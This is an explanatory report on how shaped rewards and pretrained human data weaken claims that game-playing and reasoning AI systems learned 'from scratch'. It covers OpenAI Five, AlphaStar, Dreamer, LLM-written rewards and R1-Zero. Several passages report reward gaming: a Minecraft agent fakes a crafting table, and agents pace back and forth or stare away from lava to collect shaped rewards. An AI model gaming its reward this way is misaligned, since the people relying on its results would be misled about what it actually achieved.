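Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The error for the learner with shaping is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the same as

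r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the ordinary error for a table whose entries are higher by Φ. So if the two learners have the same experiences, their entries change by the same amounts, and the tables differ by Φ throughout training.

The difference has no effect on behaviour either, as long as the agent chooses actions by comparing their values. Φ(s) is the same for all the actions in state s, so the action with the highest value is the same in both tables. Nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions meet this condition, including those that sometimes pick one at random.

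A designer who adds a potential-based reward could thus have entered the same knowledge in the table before training. In Marcus's terms, the potential is innate knowledge (k), although it reaches the agent as experience (e). A clause that bans reward shaping but doesn't cover starting values would disqualify one of Wiewiora's learners but not the other, even though they behave identically.

The exact equivalence covers Q-learning and some related methods when they use tables, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks. It also requires a potential that stays fixed during training.

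Wiewiora therefore warns that a badly chosen potential can make learning extremely slow, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Earlier research had shown that an agent may need exponentially long to find the goal for the first time if its starting values are too low. If the values are too high and the environment has no randomness, this time stays polynomial, which is far shorter in large tasks.

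### A potential that contains the solution

The most informative potential is the true value function: Φ(s) is then the total discounted reward that the best policy would earn from state s. In the 20-step corridor with γ = 0.9, this is 1 on the last square before the goal, 0.9 on the square before that, and so on back to the start. The goal itself has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. Adding the task reward and the shaping reward gives these totals:

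| Square | Potential | Step forward | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0 | −0.029 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0 | −0.074 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |

Every correct move earns zero, and every wrong move earns a negative reward. Even an agent that maximized only its next reward would find the shortest route once it had tried both moves on each square. It would never have to connect a move with a prize many steps later, which is what made the original task difficult.

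The same holds in any task. As Klassen notes, the best policy's value in the shaped task is zero from every state, so there is no long-term value left to estimate. The learner has almost nothing to learn except which actions avoid the penalties. The theorem still applies, so the best policy is unchanged.

Even a perfect hint may not be enough if the agent's starting values are unsuitable. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value function as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. With every entry in its table starting at 1, or every entry at −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Entries of 1 make every untried action look better than the correct one, and entries of −1 can make the agent stick with a wrong move it happened to try early. With entries starting at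 zero, it learned quickly.

Designers rarely know the true value function, because finding it usually means solving the task. They can often approximate it. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. This reward leaves the task unchanged, but it also tells the agent that flags matter and that it should collect them in order. A similar potential for Montezuma's Revenge would reward keys and open doors.

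Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) observe in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* that people generally rely on domain expertise to design potentials. They add that this might seem contrary to the promise of AI, which was supposed to free experts from crafting solutions by hand.

### How much experience shaping saves

The comparison between 400 steps and 20 makes shaping look better than it is, because a random walker is a weak baseline. A more useful comparison is with an agent that already explores sensibly. An agent with a curiosity bonus, for example, would also do well in the corridor, since all the unfamiliar squares lie ahead of it.

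*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses this situation. In the worst case, even the best general exploration method has to visit every state at least once, because the reward could be anywhere. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is on the right. Without a hint, it has to search nearly the whole maze, but good shaping can rule out the left half.

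Their algorithm starts with a rough estimate of each state's true value, Ṽ(s), and a number β large enough that the true value is never more than βṼ(s). It uses Ṽ to scale the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions and caps learned values at βṼ(s). If an action looks worse than the best alternative even under this limit, the agent soon stops choosing it, and so stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

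Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward that the agent loses during training compared with the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main part of their upper bound is

HβṼ_max √(S·A·T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max the highest estimate, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. S is the number of states that the estimates can't rule out. If shaping halves S, this part of the bound falls by about 30% for a given number of episodes. Put another way, the agent needs half as many episodes to bring its average loss per episode below a given level.

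Simulations matched the theory. Shaping helped a lot in a corridor that ran in both directions from the start, where the agent could ignore one side, and much less in a corridor that ran in only one. Moderate errors in the estimates made little difference, but large ones slowed learning.

The algorithm uses its estimates to guide exploration rather than simply adding potential differences to the reward. The bound therefore describes how much the information helps a learner designed to exploit it, and it may help an ordinary agent less.

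Li and colleagues proved a bound for potential-based shaping itself, which they believe is the first for agents that explore without building a model of the environment. It requires potentials that are at least as high as the true values but no higher than H, the number of steps in an episode. For combinations of state and action that the potential can rule out, the bound grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶, which makes this part of it 20 times smaller in episodes of 20 steps. Both results are upper limits on the loss, so actual savings may be quite different.

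Li and colleagues calculate their potentials from recordings of other agents, and they show that such data can be misleading. In one example, a robot is learning to walk, and the true value of a stable posture is 5.5, against 5.0 for an unstable one. Standard methods applied to recordings of an incompetent walker give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable. A potential based on these numbers would penalize the robot for steadying itself. The best policy would stay the same, but the robot would find it harder to learn. The method Li and colleagues propose gives 9.5 and 9.0, which are too high but in the right order.

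A system can also learn its shaping rewards from its own experience. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a simple task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. When both are 20, the expected amount of experience needed to learn the task is at least 1,048,575 with the task reward alone and 840 with an exploration bonus. With the bonus and a self-learned shaping reward, it is at most 42. A large reduction in the experience needed is therefore not evidence that a person gave the system the answer. A resolver has to know where the shaping reward came from to determine that.

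### What a clause has to specify

Whether an added reward can change the best policy and whether it supplies people's knowledge of the solution are separate questions. All four combinations are possible:

| Added reward | Can change the best policy | Supplies knowledge of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same potential in every state, zero when the episode ends | No | No |
| Potential based on distance to the goal | No | Yes |
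| Curiosity bonus | Yes | No |
| Bonus for progress with no penalty for retreat | Yes | Yes |

Developers who use a distance-based potential can truthfully write that their shaping "preserves the optimal policy". This means only that they didn't change the goal, but a resolver might take it to mean that the system had no help. The potential is domain knowledge by the source test, because someone used their knowledge of where the goal was to write it. It is also domain knowledge by the replacement test if the other tasks have their goals elsewhere.

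Under Bahrpeyma's definition, a ban on all reward shaping would exclude curiosity bonuses, even though they contain no hints about the solution. It would still allow a designer to put the hints a shaping reward would give into the starting values instead. A ban only on rewards that change the best policy would allow shaping with the true value function, which is the most complete hint a designer can give.

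Gupta and colleagues report that potential-based shaping is rare in applications, and that the rewards in some large systems, including OpenAI's player for the video game Dota 2, are heavily handcrafted from prior knowledge. Such rewards may both supply knowledge and change the best policy. A question writer who includes a clause about shaping therefore has to specify whether it forbids changing the goal, supplying knowledge of the solution, or both.

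## Shaped rewards in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft

The best-known agents for Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft all received rewards during training for more than the final result. These games last for thousands of decisions, so a reward only for winning, or for finding a diamond, would be very sparse. The added rewards differ in who wrote them, how much knowledge of the game they contain, and whether they change the goal. Only the Minecraft team presented its result as learning "from scratch".

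### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 time steps for OpenAI Five, the agent that OpenAI trained for ten months by having it play against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

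Their full table has 21 rewards, one for winning and 20 for other things. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | One hero |
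| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | One hero |

The team penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that they wanted to reduce the total reward. They wrote the rewards at the start of the project, using their familiarity with the game, and chose things that human players generally agree are good. By the source test, nearly the whole table is domain knowledge.

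The program also subtracts the enemies' average reward from each hero's. It multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. After half an hour, destroying a barracks is worth about 1.3 instead of 6, while winning is still worth 5.

Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards "loosely" on potential-based shaping and state that its guarantees don't apply. They don't apply to the gold reward, for example, because a hero who gains 100 gold receives 0.6 and keeps it after losing the gold, so it can receive the same 0.6 again for regaining it. Potential-based shaping would subtract the reward when the gold was lost. The health reward is closer to this, since damage subtracts as much reward as healing it adds. But losing the first half of a hero's health subtracts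 about 0.56 and losing the second half about 1.44, so even this reward includes a judgement about when health matters.

An accidental finding suggests that the shaped reward had diverged from the real goal of winning. While debugging, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. It earned about the same shaped reward as the original, which the team believes is why training had never found the improvement.

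Hand-written scripts also chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, bought their items, decided which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The team believed the agent could eventually do better without these scripts, but saw no reason to remove them once it was superhuman. The agent read about 16,000 values from the game's programming interface instead of the screen, and it could play only 17 of the 117 heroes. The team used human games only to set the frequencies with which a program inserted random items into the shopping lists during training.

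In a small experiment, the team trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, where random play scores 0. A scripted program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 100, and the agent that beat the world champions scored 254. A 10-point lead means winning about 85% of games, so the win-only agent was far from championship level. It also needed much more experience than an agent with shaped rewards. After watching its games, the team thought it coordinated late fights well but played the opening poorly.

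This is good evidence that an agent can learn a fair amount of Dota 2 without hints in the reward. But it doesn't isolate the effect of shaping, because the team also lengthened the agent's reward horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. The project didn't show that an agent could reach the top without shaped rewards, which the team wrote were important for successful training. OpenAI concluded that self-play can produce superhuman performance on a difficult task. That is compatible with all this help, so a resolver should not read it as a claim that the agent learned unaided.

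### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, usually one against one. In 2019, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that its main reward was much simpler than OpenAI Five's: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount.

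Most of the human help came from recorded games. The agent first learned to imitate the play in 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then in 16,000 wins by much stronger players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those it had learned by imitation.

The agent could also earn extra rewards for following a human strategy. The program picked a replay, extracted the first 20 buildings and units the player had made, and recorded what appeared later in the game. The agent earned more the closer its own game came to the player's in these respects. Each kind of extra reward was active a quarter of the time. While one is active, an agent may earn more total reward by following a human opening than by choosing another that wins more often, so these rewards can change the best policy as well as supply knowledge.

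Vinyals and colleagues used human strategies to keep the agent trying options that training would otherwise discourage. An agent that fights well with ground units will play worse at first if it tries aircraft, so it learns to avoid them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

The team measured the value of human data by adding one form of it at a time. Ratings are on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

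| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "Very Easy" computer opponent scored 418, so the agent without human data was weaker than an opponent meant for novices. The experiment used one map, one race and a shortened training run, and more training might have helped. Still, the drop from 1,540 to 149 is large, and the rewards for following strategies account for at most 140 points of it. Those 140 points also include the effect of showing the agent the strategy as an input.

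AlphaStar had another aid that contained no human knowledge but, like reset access, gave it privileged access to the environment. During training, the network that estimated the chance of winning received information about the opponent's side of the game. In a separate test, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

DeepMind (2019) said, accurately, that it had used general-purpose techniques to learn "directly from game data", which included nearly a million games played by people. In the paper, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which strategy statistics to use "required domain knowledge", and they note that OpenAI Five relied on handcrafted rewards and hard-coded subsystems. However, OpenAI Five used almost no human games.

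### Dreamer and the twelve milestones

In Minecraft, a player explores a randomly generated world of blocks and needs a series of tools to reach the diamonds deep underground. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises inside those predictions. They call it the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". Dreamer used the same settings for more than 150 other tasks, so it does very well on the same-settings test.

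The agent got 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each one restored. Hafner and colleagues included in the agent's inputs the largest number of each item it had held so far, so that it could tell which milestones it had reached.

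The agent chose among 25 actions. Some of these crafted or equipped an item in one step, so the agent never had to arrange ingredients with a mouse. The team also made blocks break within a few time steps. Normally a player has to hold down a button for up to several hundred steps, and an untrained agent acting at random would choose that action 400 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. The team argued that holding a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, and followed earlier work in speeding up block breaking. This changes the game rather than giving the agent a hint about it, but a forecasting question about "Minecraft" might not allow the change.

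Dreamer's milestone rewards are not potential-based shaping. Suppose the real task is to find a diamond, and let the potential Φ be the number of other milestones reached so far. With no discount, each new milestone raises Φ by 1 and earns 1 point, as the theorem requires. But Φ must also return to zero when the episode ends, so an agent that had reached all 11 would have to lose 11 points. Dreamer's agent keeps those points, so it can collect 11 of the 12 available, or 92%, without finding a diamond.

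This can change the best policy. Suppose a cautious route always leads to an iron pickaxe and finds a diamond in 10% of episodes, while a riskier one yields the pickaxe in 70% and a diamond in 30%. If the agent already has the first ten items, the cautious route earns an average of 1.1 more points and the risky one 1.0, so the agent should take the cautious route, whereas an agent rewarded only for diamonds should take the risky one. In practice the conflict is probably mild, because each milestone is rewarded only once and most are necessary for the diamond.

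Discounting makes the departure from the theorem larger. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so correct shaping would subtract 0.033 points from an agent that had reached 11 milestones on every step without a new one. At the same discount factor, the reward of 1 for a diamond ten minutes (12,000 steps) away is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the start. Without the nearer milestone rewards, a diamond would have almost no influence on the agent's early decisions.

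Even a reward given only once can go wrong if the program detects the wrong event. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another Minecraft agent that clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, so that the item seemed to appear. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having a usable one, which hampered its later progress.

Hafner and colleagues took the milestones from the MineRL competition, an established Minecraft benchmark, but replaced its unequal rewards with 1 point each and added the rewards for health. They call the rewards "sparse", while *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) calls the benchmark's measure a "shaped milestone reward". Both descriptions make sense, because twelve rewards in up to 36,000 steps are sparse, but 11 of them are hints if the goal is a diamond.

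The milestones came from the benchmark, so Dreamer's developers couldn't pick ones that suited it, and other algorithms trained on the same task. This matters a good deal when comparing algorithms. Several of the others reached the iron pickaxe but none found a diamond, whereas every Dreamer agent did, so the milestones were not enough on their own. Who chose the milestones matters much less for the claim of learning from scratch. Someone who knew the game still arranged them to lead an agent towards the diamond, and the agent gets the same hint whoever chose them.

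The team reports no run with a reward only for the diamond, so its results don't show whether Dreamer could have found one without the other 11 rewards. The claim to use no human data doesn't extend to the next version. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which found diamonds after training entirely on recorded play. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the recordings came from 2,500 hours of human play, and the training also used Minecraft-specific rewards.

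### When a language model writes the reward

An experiment with a different agent comes close to providing the missing comparison. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used a Minecraft-like game that gives a reward only for the final diamond. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, made minimal progress. The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, divide the task into subgoals and write code to detect and reward each one. PPO then consistently completed the whole sequence. The agent also received a description of its current subgoal, so the added rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

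Creus Castanver and colleagues say that well-designed rewards of this kind preserve the best policy, though they can still contain hints.

No person wrote these hints, so they would pass the source test if it were read literally. But language models contain a lot of information about Minecraft from text that people wrote. *From Laws to Motivation* (2024) gives the example of a model that can state the recipe for a wooden pickaxe (three planks and two sticks). *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) lists this kind of stored knowledge as one advantage of having language models write rewards. A program that tries a thousand random bonuses can find out that planks matter only through trials in the game, whereas GPT-4o could have that information before the first episode.

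*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is a harder case, because its developers had some reason to think GPT-4 did not know the tasks. They gave it a task description and the part of a robot simulator's code that defines the available measurements and actions. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, the program trained an agent on each, and GPT-4 revised the best one using a summary of its training. Five runs of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by expert researchers on 83% of 29 tasks.

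Ma and colleagues note that the benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model had probably read little about them. That is a fair argument about these particular tasks, but *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) points out that reward code for simulated robots is available on the internet, so a model can be expected to write variations on it. People also supplied the measure of success that the program used to choose among the candidates. The final hint therefore came partly from general human knowledge about rewarding robots and partly from trial and error in the simulator.

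In the Minecraft paper *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to keep strategy out of the instructions they gave GPT-4. For example, they didn't mention lava, which often kills players underground. But in describing the diamond search, they told the model to explore horizontally, face a diamond and approach it. The reward code could also read the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, although the agent didn't receive this information when it played.

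GPT-4's first reward encouraged movement, and the agent collected it by walking back and forth, much like the bicycle that rode in circles. GPT-4 examined failed episodes and changed the code to reward visiting new places. It then added a penalty for seeing lava, and the agent stared up or down in response. After another revision restricted the camera angle, the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

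Li and colleagues limited intermediate rewards to 0.1, 0 or −0.1 so that GPT-4 would not have to tune numbers. In a tree-finding task, the agent earned a reward for getting closer to a tree and a penalty for moving away. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the reward does not depend on how far the agent moves. Five short steps forward and one long step back to the start would earn 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so an agent could in principle collect reward without ending up any closer to a tree.

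The agents had also learned by imitation from 153 hours of play by another program, which used handcrafted controls. These are the success rates for finding diamond ore, starting underground with an iron pickaxe:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only for success | 0.5% |
| With a curiosity bonus | 39.3% |
| With GPT-4's reward, checked but not revised after play | 40.5% |
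| With GPT-4's reward, revised after failed episodes | 45.2% |

The comparison with 0.5% overstates the language model's contribution. Compared with imitation, GPT-4's reward added 1.6 percentage points before GPT-4 had seen any episodes and another 4.7 after it had. The larger gain depended on the agent's own experience, though GPT-4 interpreted it. On the full task of obtaining a diamond in a forest, the rewards raised success from 28.8% to 36.5%. On open plains, where the imitator could not get wood, they raised it from 0% to 28.1%.

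Removing people from this process has been difficult. When *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) tested two methods that write rewards as code, both needed expert demonstrations or specialised domain knowledge. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for often needing human feedback or extensive search. Its own method has a language model split the task into short subtasks, which makes the rewards simpler to write, but the list of subtasks still gives the agent a hint about how to do the task.

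A resolver could ask the developers to repeat the experiment with the game's items renamed and its recipes changed. If the model's first reward then became useless, most of the hint had come from text about the game. If the model produced a useful reward after observing the agent's play, it could also get the hint from experience.

### How far shaping weakens each claim

This ranking orders the systems by how much their added rewards weaken a claim of learning from scratch, from most to least. It excludes imitation, scripts and other help.

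1. OpenAI Five. The developers wrote 20 extra rewards from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and these pulled training away from the goal of winning. The win-only agent is a partial defence, but it was nowhere near championship level.
2. ARM-FM's diamond agent. GPT-4o supplied the whole sequence of subgoals, and the same algorithm made minimal progress without this help. The agent still had to learn how to move, look around and mine.
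3. Dreamer. Its 11 intermediate milestones give a similar hint, and the discount factor suggests that it needed them. It ranks lower because the benchmark set the same milestones for every algorithm, and the others never found a diamond. "From scratch" is a fair description of how Dreamer learned the benchmark task, but not of learning to find diamonds without hints.
4. Eureka. Its robots depended on detailed shaped rewards, but the program found many of the details by testing candidates, and GPT-4 had probably read little about the particular tasks.
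5. Auto MC-Reward. GPT-4's rewards improved an agent that could already find diamonds in a forest by imitation. They made a much larger difference on the plains.
6. AlphaStar. The rewards for following human strategies added at most 140 of its 1,540 rating points, or 520 if the penalty for departing from human play also counts as shaping. Imitation had already ruled out any claim of learning from scratch. A clause that banned only hand-written rewards would exclude OpenAI Five but could admit AlphaStar, which relied far more on human games.

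## Knowledge learned from human data

A language model trained on web text contains almost no hard-coded knowledge of any particular game. No programmer entered the position of a key or wrote a bonus for reaching it. But the training text may have included the game's rules, several walkthroughs and perhaps its source code, and the model may have retained much of this. Such a model satisfies a clause that forbids hard-coded knowledge, even though it hasn't learned the game from first principles.

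### Two readings of the same clause

Suppose a pretrained model finishes a game on its first attempt, and a forecasting question counts the result only if the system had no "domain knowledge". The argument for counting it runs:

1. The clause excludes knowledge that people put into a system for the sake of this task.
2. The developers trained the model on general text and added nothing for this game.
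3. So the clause doesn't exclude the result.

The argument against counting it runs:

1. The clause excludes any knowledge of this task that the system had before its first move, however it got there.
2. The model had read how to finish the game.
3. So the clause excludes the result.

Both conclusions follow from their premises, and both factual premises can be true of the same model. The disagreement is about what the clause means, so learning more about the model won't settle it.

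The tests for domain knowledge give different results here too. The model passes the replacement test because the developers don't have to replace anything before it plays a different game, the same-settings test because they use the same settings for every game, and the source test because nobody used knowledge of this game in deciding to collect the walkthrough. It fails the length test because a full walkthrough contains most of the information in a solution. To apply the removal test, someone would have to train a second large model on the same text with everything about the game removed.

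Older clauses rarely make clear whether they exclude knowledge learned from human data. "No game-specific knowledge", from the 2016 survey, seems to exclude a memorised walkthrough. "Un-augmented with domain knowledge", from the 2021 Metaculus question, seems to allow one, because developers who let a pretrained model play the game haven't augmented it with anything. Neither phrase mentions training text, which is understandable because most game-playing agents of the time started with random settings, so people had written in almost all their prior knowledge. AlphaStar, which learned from human replays, was an exception. The more recent Gambonanza prize does have a rule about training data.

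### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know when they play an unfamiliar game. They built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. They also made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

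| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and all platforms and ladders look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
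| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Disguising the physics mattered less. When the team rotated the game by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, the average time rose to about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect.

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did in the version with plain blocks. Knowing what a key looks like gave people the same hint that an agent gets when a designer adds a bonus for picking one up. The 20-minute figure probably understates how hard the last version was, because many players gave up even after the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

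The team also tried a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus on a simpler game. The agent took about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures were familiar, while people took about 3,000 with familiar pictures and 6,500 without. The only kind of disguise that slowed the agent was making similar things look different, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in preference for visual similarity.

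These results support an argument for letting pretrained models count when a question compares machines with people. Human scores come from people who have spent years learning about ladders, keys and monsters, and that knowledge may have saved them most of their playing time. A rule that the machine must start without prior knowledge denies it the same advantage.

General knowledge, such as what keys are for, is different from knowing the solution to a particular game. Dubey's players had never seen the game, so they still had to find the route, and they died about three times on the way. If they had memorised a walkthrough, their times would not have measured how people handle an unfamiliar game. A fair comparison with newcomers should therefore allow general experience but exclude knowledge of the game's solution.

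This reply seems right, but it leaves many intermediate cases unresolved. A model's training data may include guides to the game's sequel, or to thousands of other platform games, far more than any newcomer has read. A question writer who allows "general knowledge" still has to decide whether that includes these guides.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Several recent systems have "zero" in their names, but the word refers to different things. One of the best known is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it learned to reason through "pure reinforcement learning". For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct results and the required format. The training algorithm then compared each reward r with the others in the group:

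A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format rewards are equal, A is about 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so A is 0 for every answer and the group provides no training signal.

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% without the fine-tuning on worked solutions that usually comes first. But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books, and people supplied its training questions and reference answers.

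In an appendix, DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's exploration as "independent of human priors" but acknowledges that the base model had seen a significant amount of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not set out to include them. The version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that pretrained models, like the one R1-Zero started from, "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

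*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) removed the human questions as well. Its model writes short programs and turns them into puzzles. Given a program and an input, it must predict the output; given a program and an output, it must find an input that produces that output; given examples of inputs and outputs, it must write the program. Python runs the code and checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for the puzzles it sets. This reward is 1 minus its own success rate, or zero if it always or never succeeds, so it earns most for puzzles it can solve only occasionally.

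The team supplied only one example, a program that returns its input, and notes that the model could have started without it. Its best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on mathematics and coding tests, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human questions.

Still, Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. Training raised the average score of the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter coding models by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, so the models that started out more capable gained more. The 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it trained only on programming puzzles it generated itself. Training most likely helped it use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining. They compare their method to AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's network started with random weights.

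Later papers also use "zero" and "from scratch" loosely. *LongZero* (2026) distinguishes methods that remove only the answer labels from methods that also remove the questions, but neither kind removes pretraining. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes R-Zero, in which one model sets problems for another, as improving "from scratch", and *MM-Zero* (2026) uses "zero-data" for training that begins with pretrained vision-language models. Some self-play methods also need human text during training. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one of them, SPICE, draws its tasks from collections of human documents.

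Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) came much closer to literally learning from first principles in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two networks, both starting from random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner tries to predict the bytes that the programs print. The more closely a program's effect on the learner would match the learner's recent progress, the more reward the generator gets. Random noise earns little because it contains nothing to learn.

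The learner never trained on text, images or music, yet its predictions of all three improved steadily as the team used more computation. A learner trained on programs from a fixed distribution improved much more slowly, so letting the generator adapt helped. These results are good evidence that some general structure can be learned without human data. The main tests measured only how well the learner predicted the next byte, so they aren't evidence that it can play a game or solve an equation.

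People still made important choices. They tried several rewards before picking one, and they chose settings such as the learning rate by checking predictions on web text and DNA. Cowsik and colleagues call this "limited leakage".

| System | Started from | Did without | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Model pretrained on web pages and e-books | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Pretraining text, questions, reference answers |
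| Absolute Zero | Pretrained language models | Questions and answers | Pretraining text, types of puzzle, Python checks |
| MM-Zero | Pretrained vision-language models | Outside training data in the self-improvement stage | Pretraining data, division into roles |
| Self-play pretraining | Random settings | Natural data for adjusting the networks | Programming language, reward, settings chosen with natural data |

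### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

A developer might concede that R1-Zero began with human knowledge but argue that it learned its reasoning skills afterwards. Researchers have tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, which gives it a 99.4% chance of solving each one at least once in 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate rises from 2% to 45% on a single attempt but falls from 99.4% to 50% within 256 attempts.

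*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest questions it had solved in another test, and found valid reasoning in at least one answer to 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

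Four of the eight researchers on this paper also worked on *Absolute Zero*, which came out a month later.

Later work has found that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total number it could solve could fall even while it gained new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds such abilities by combining simpler skills that the model already has.

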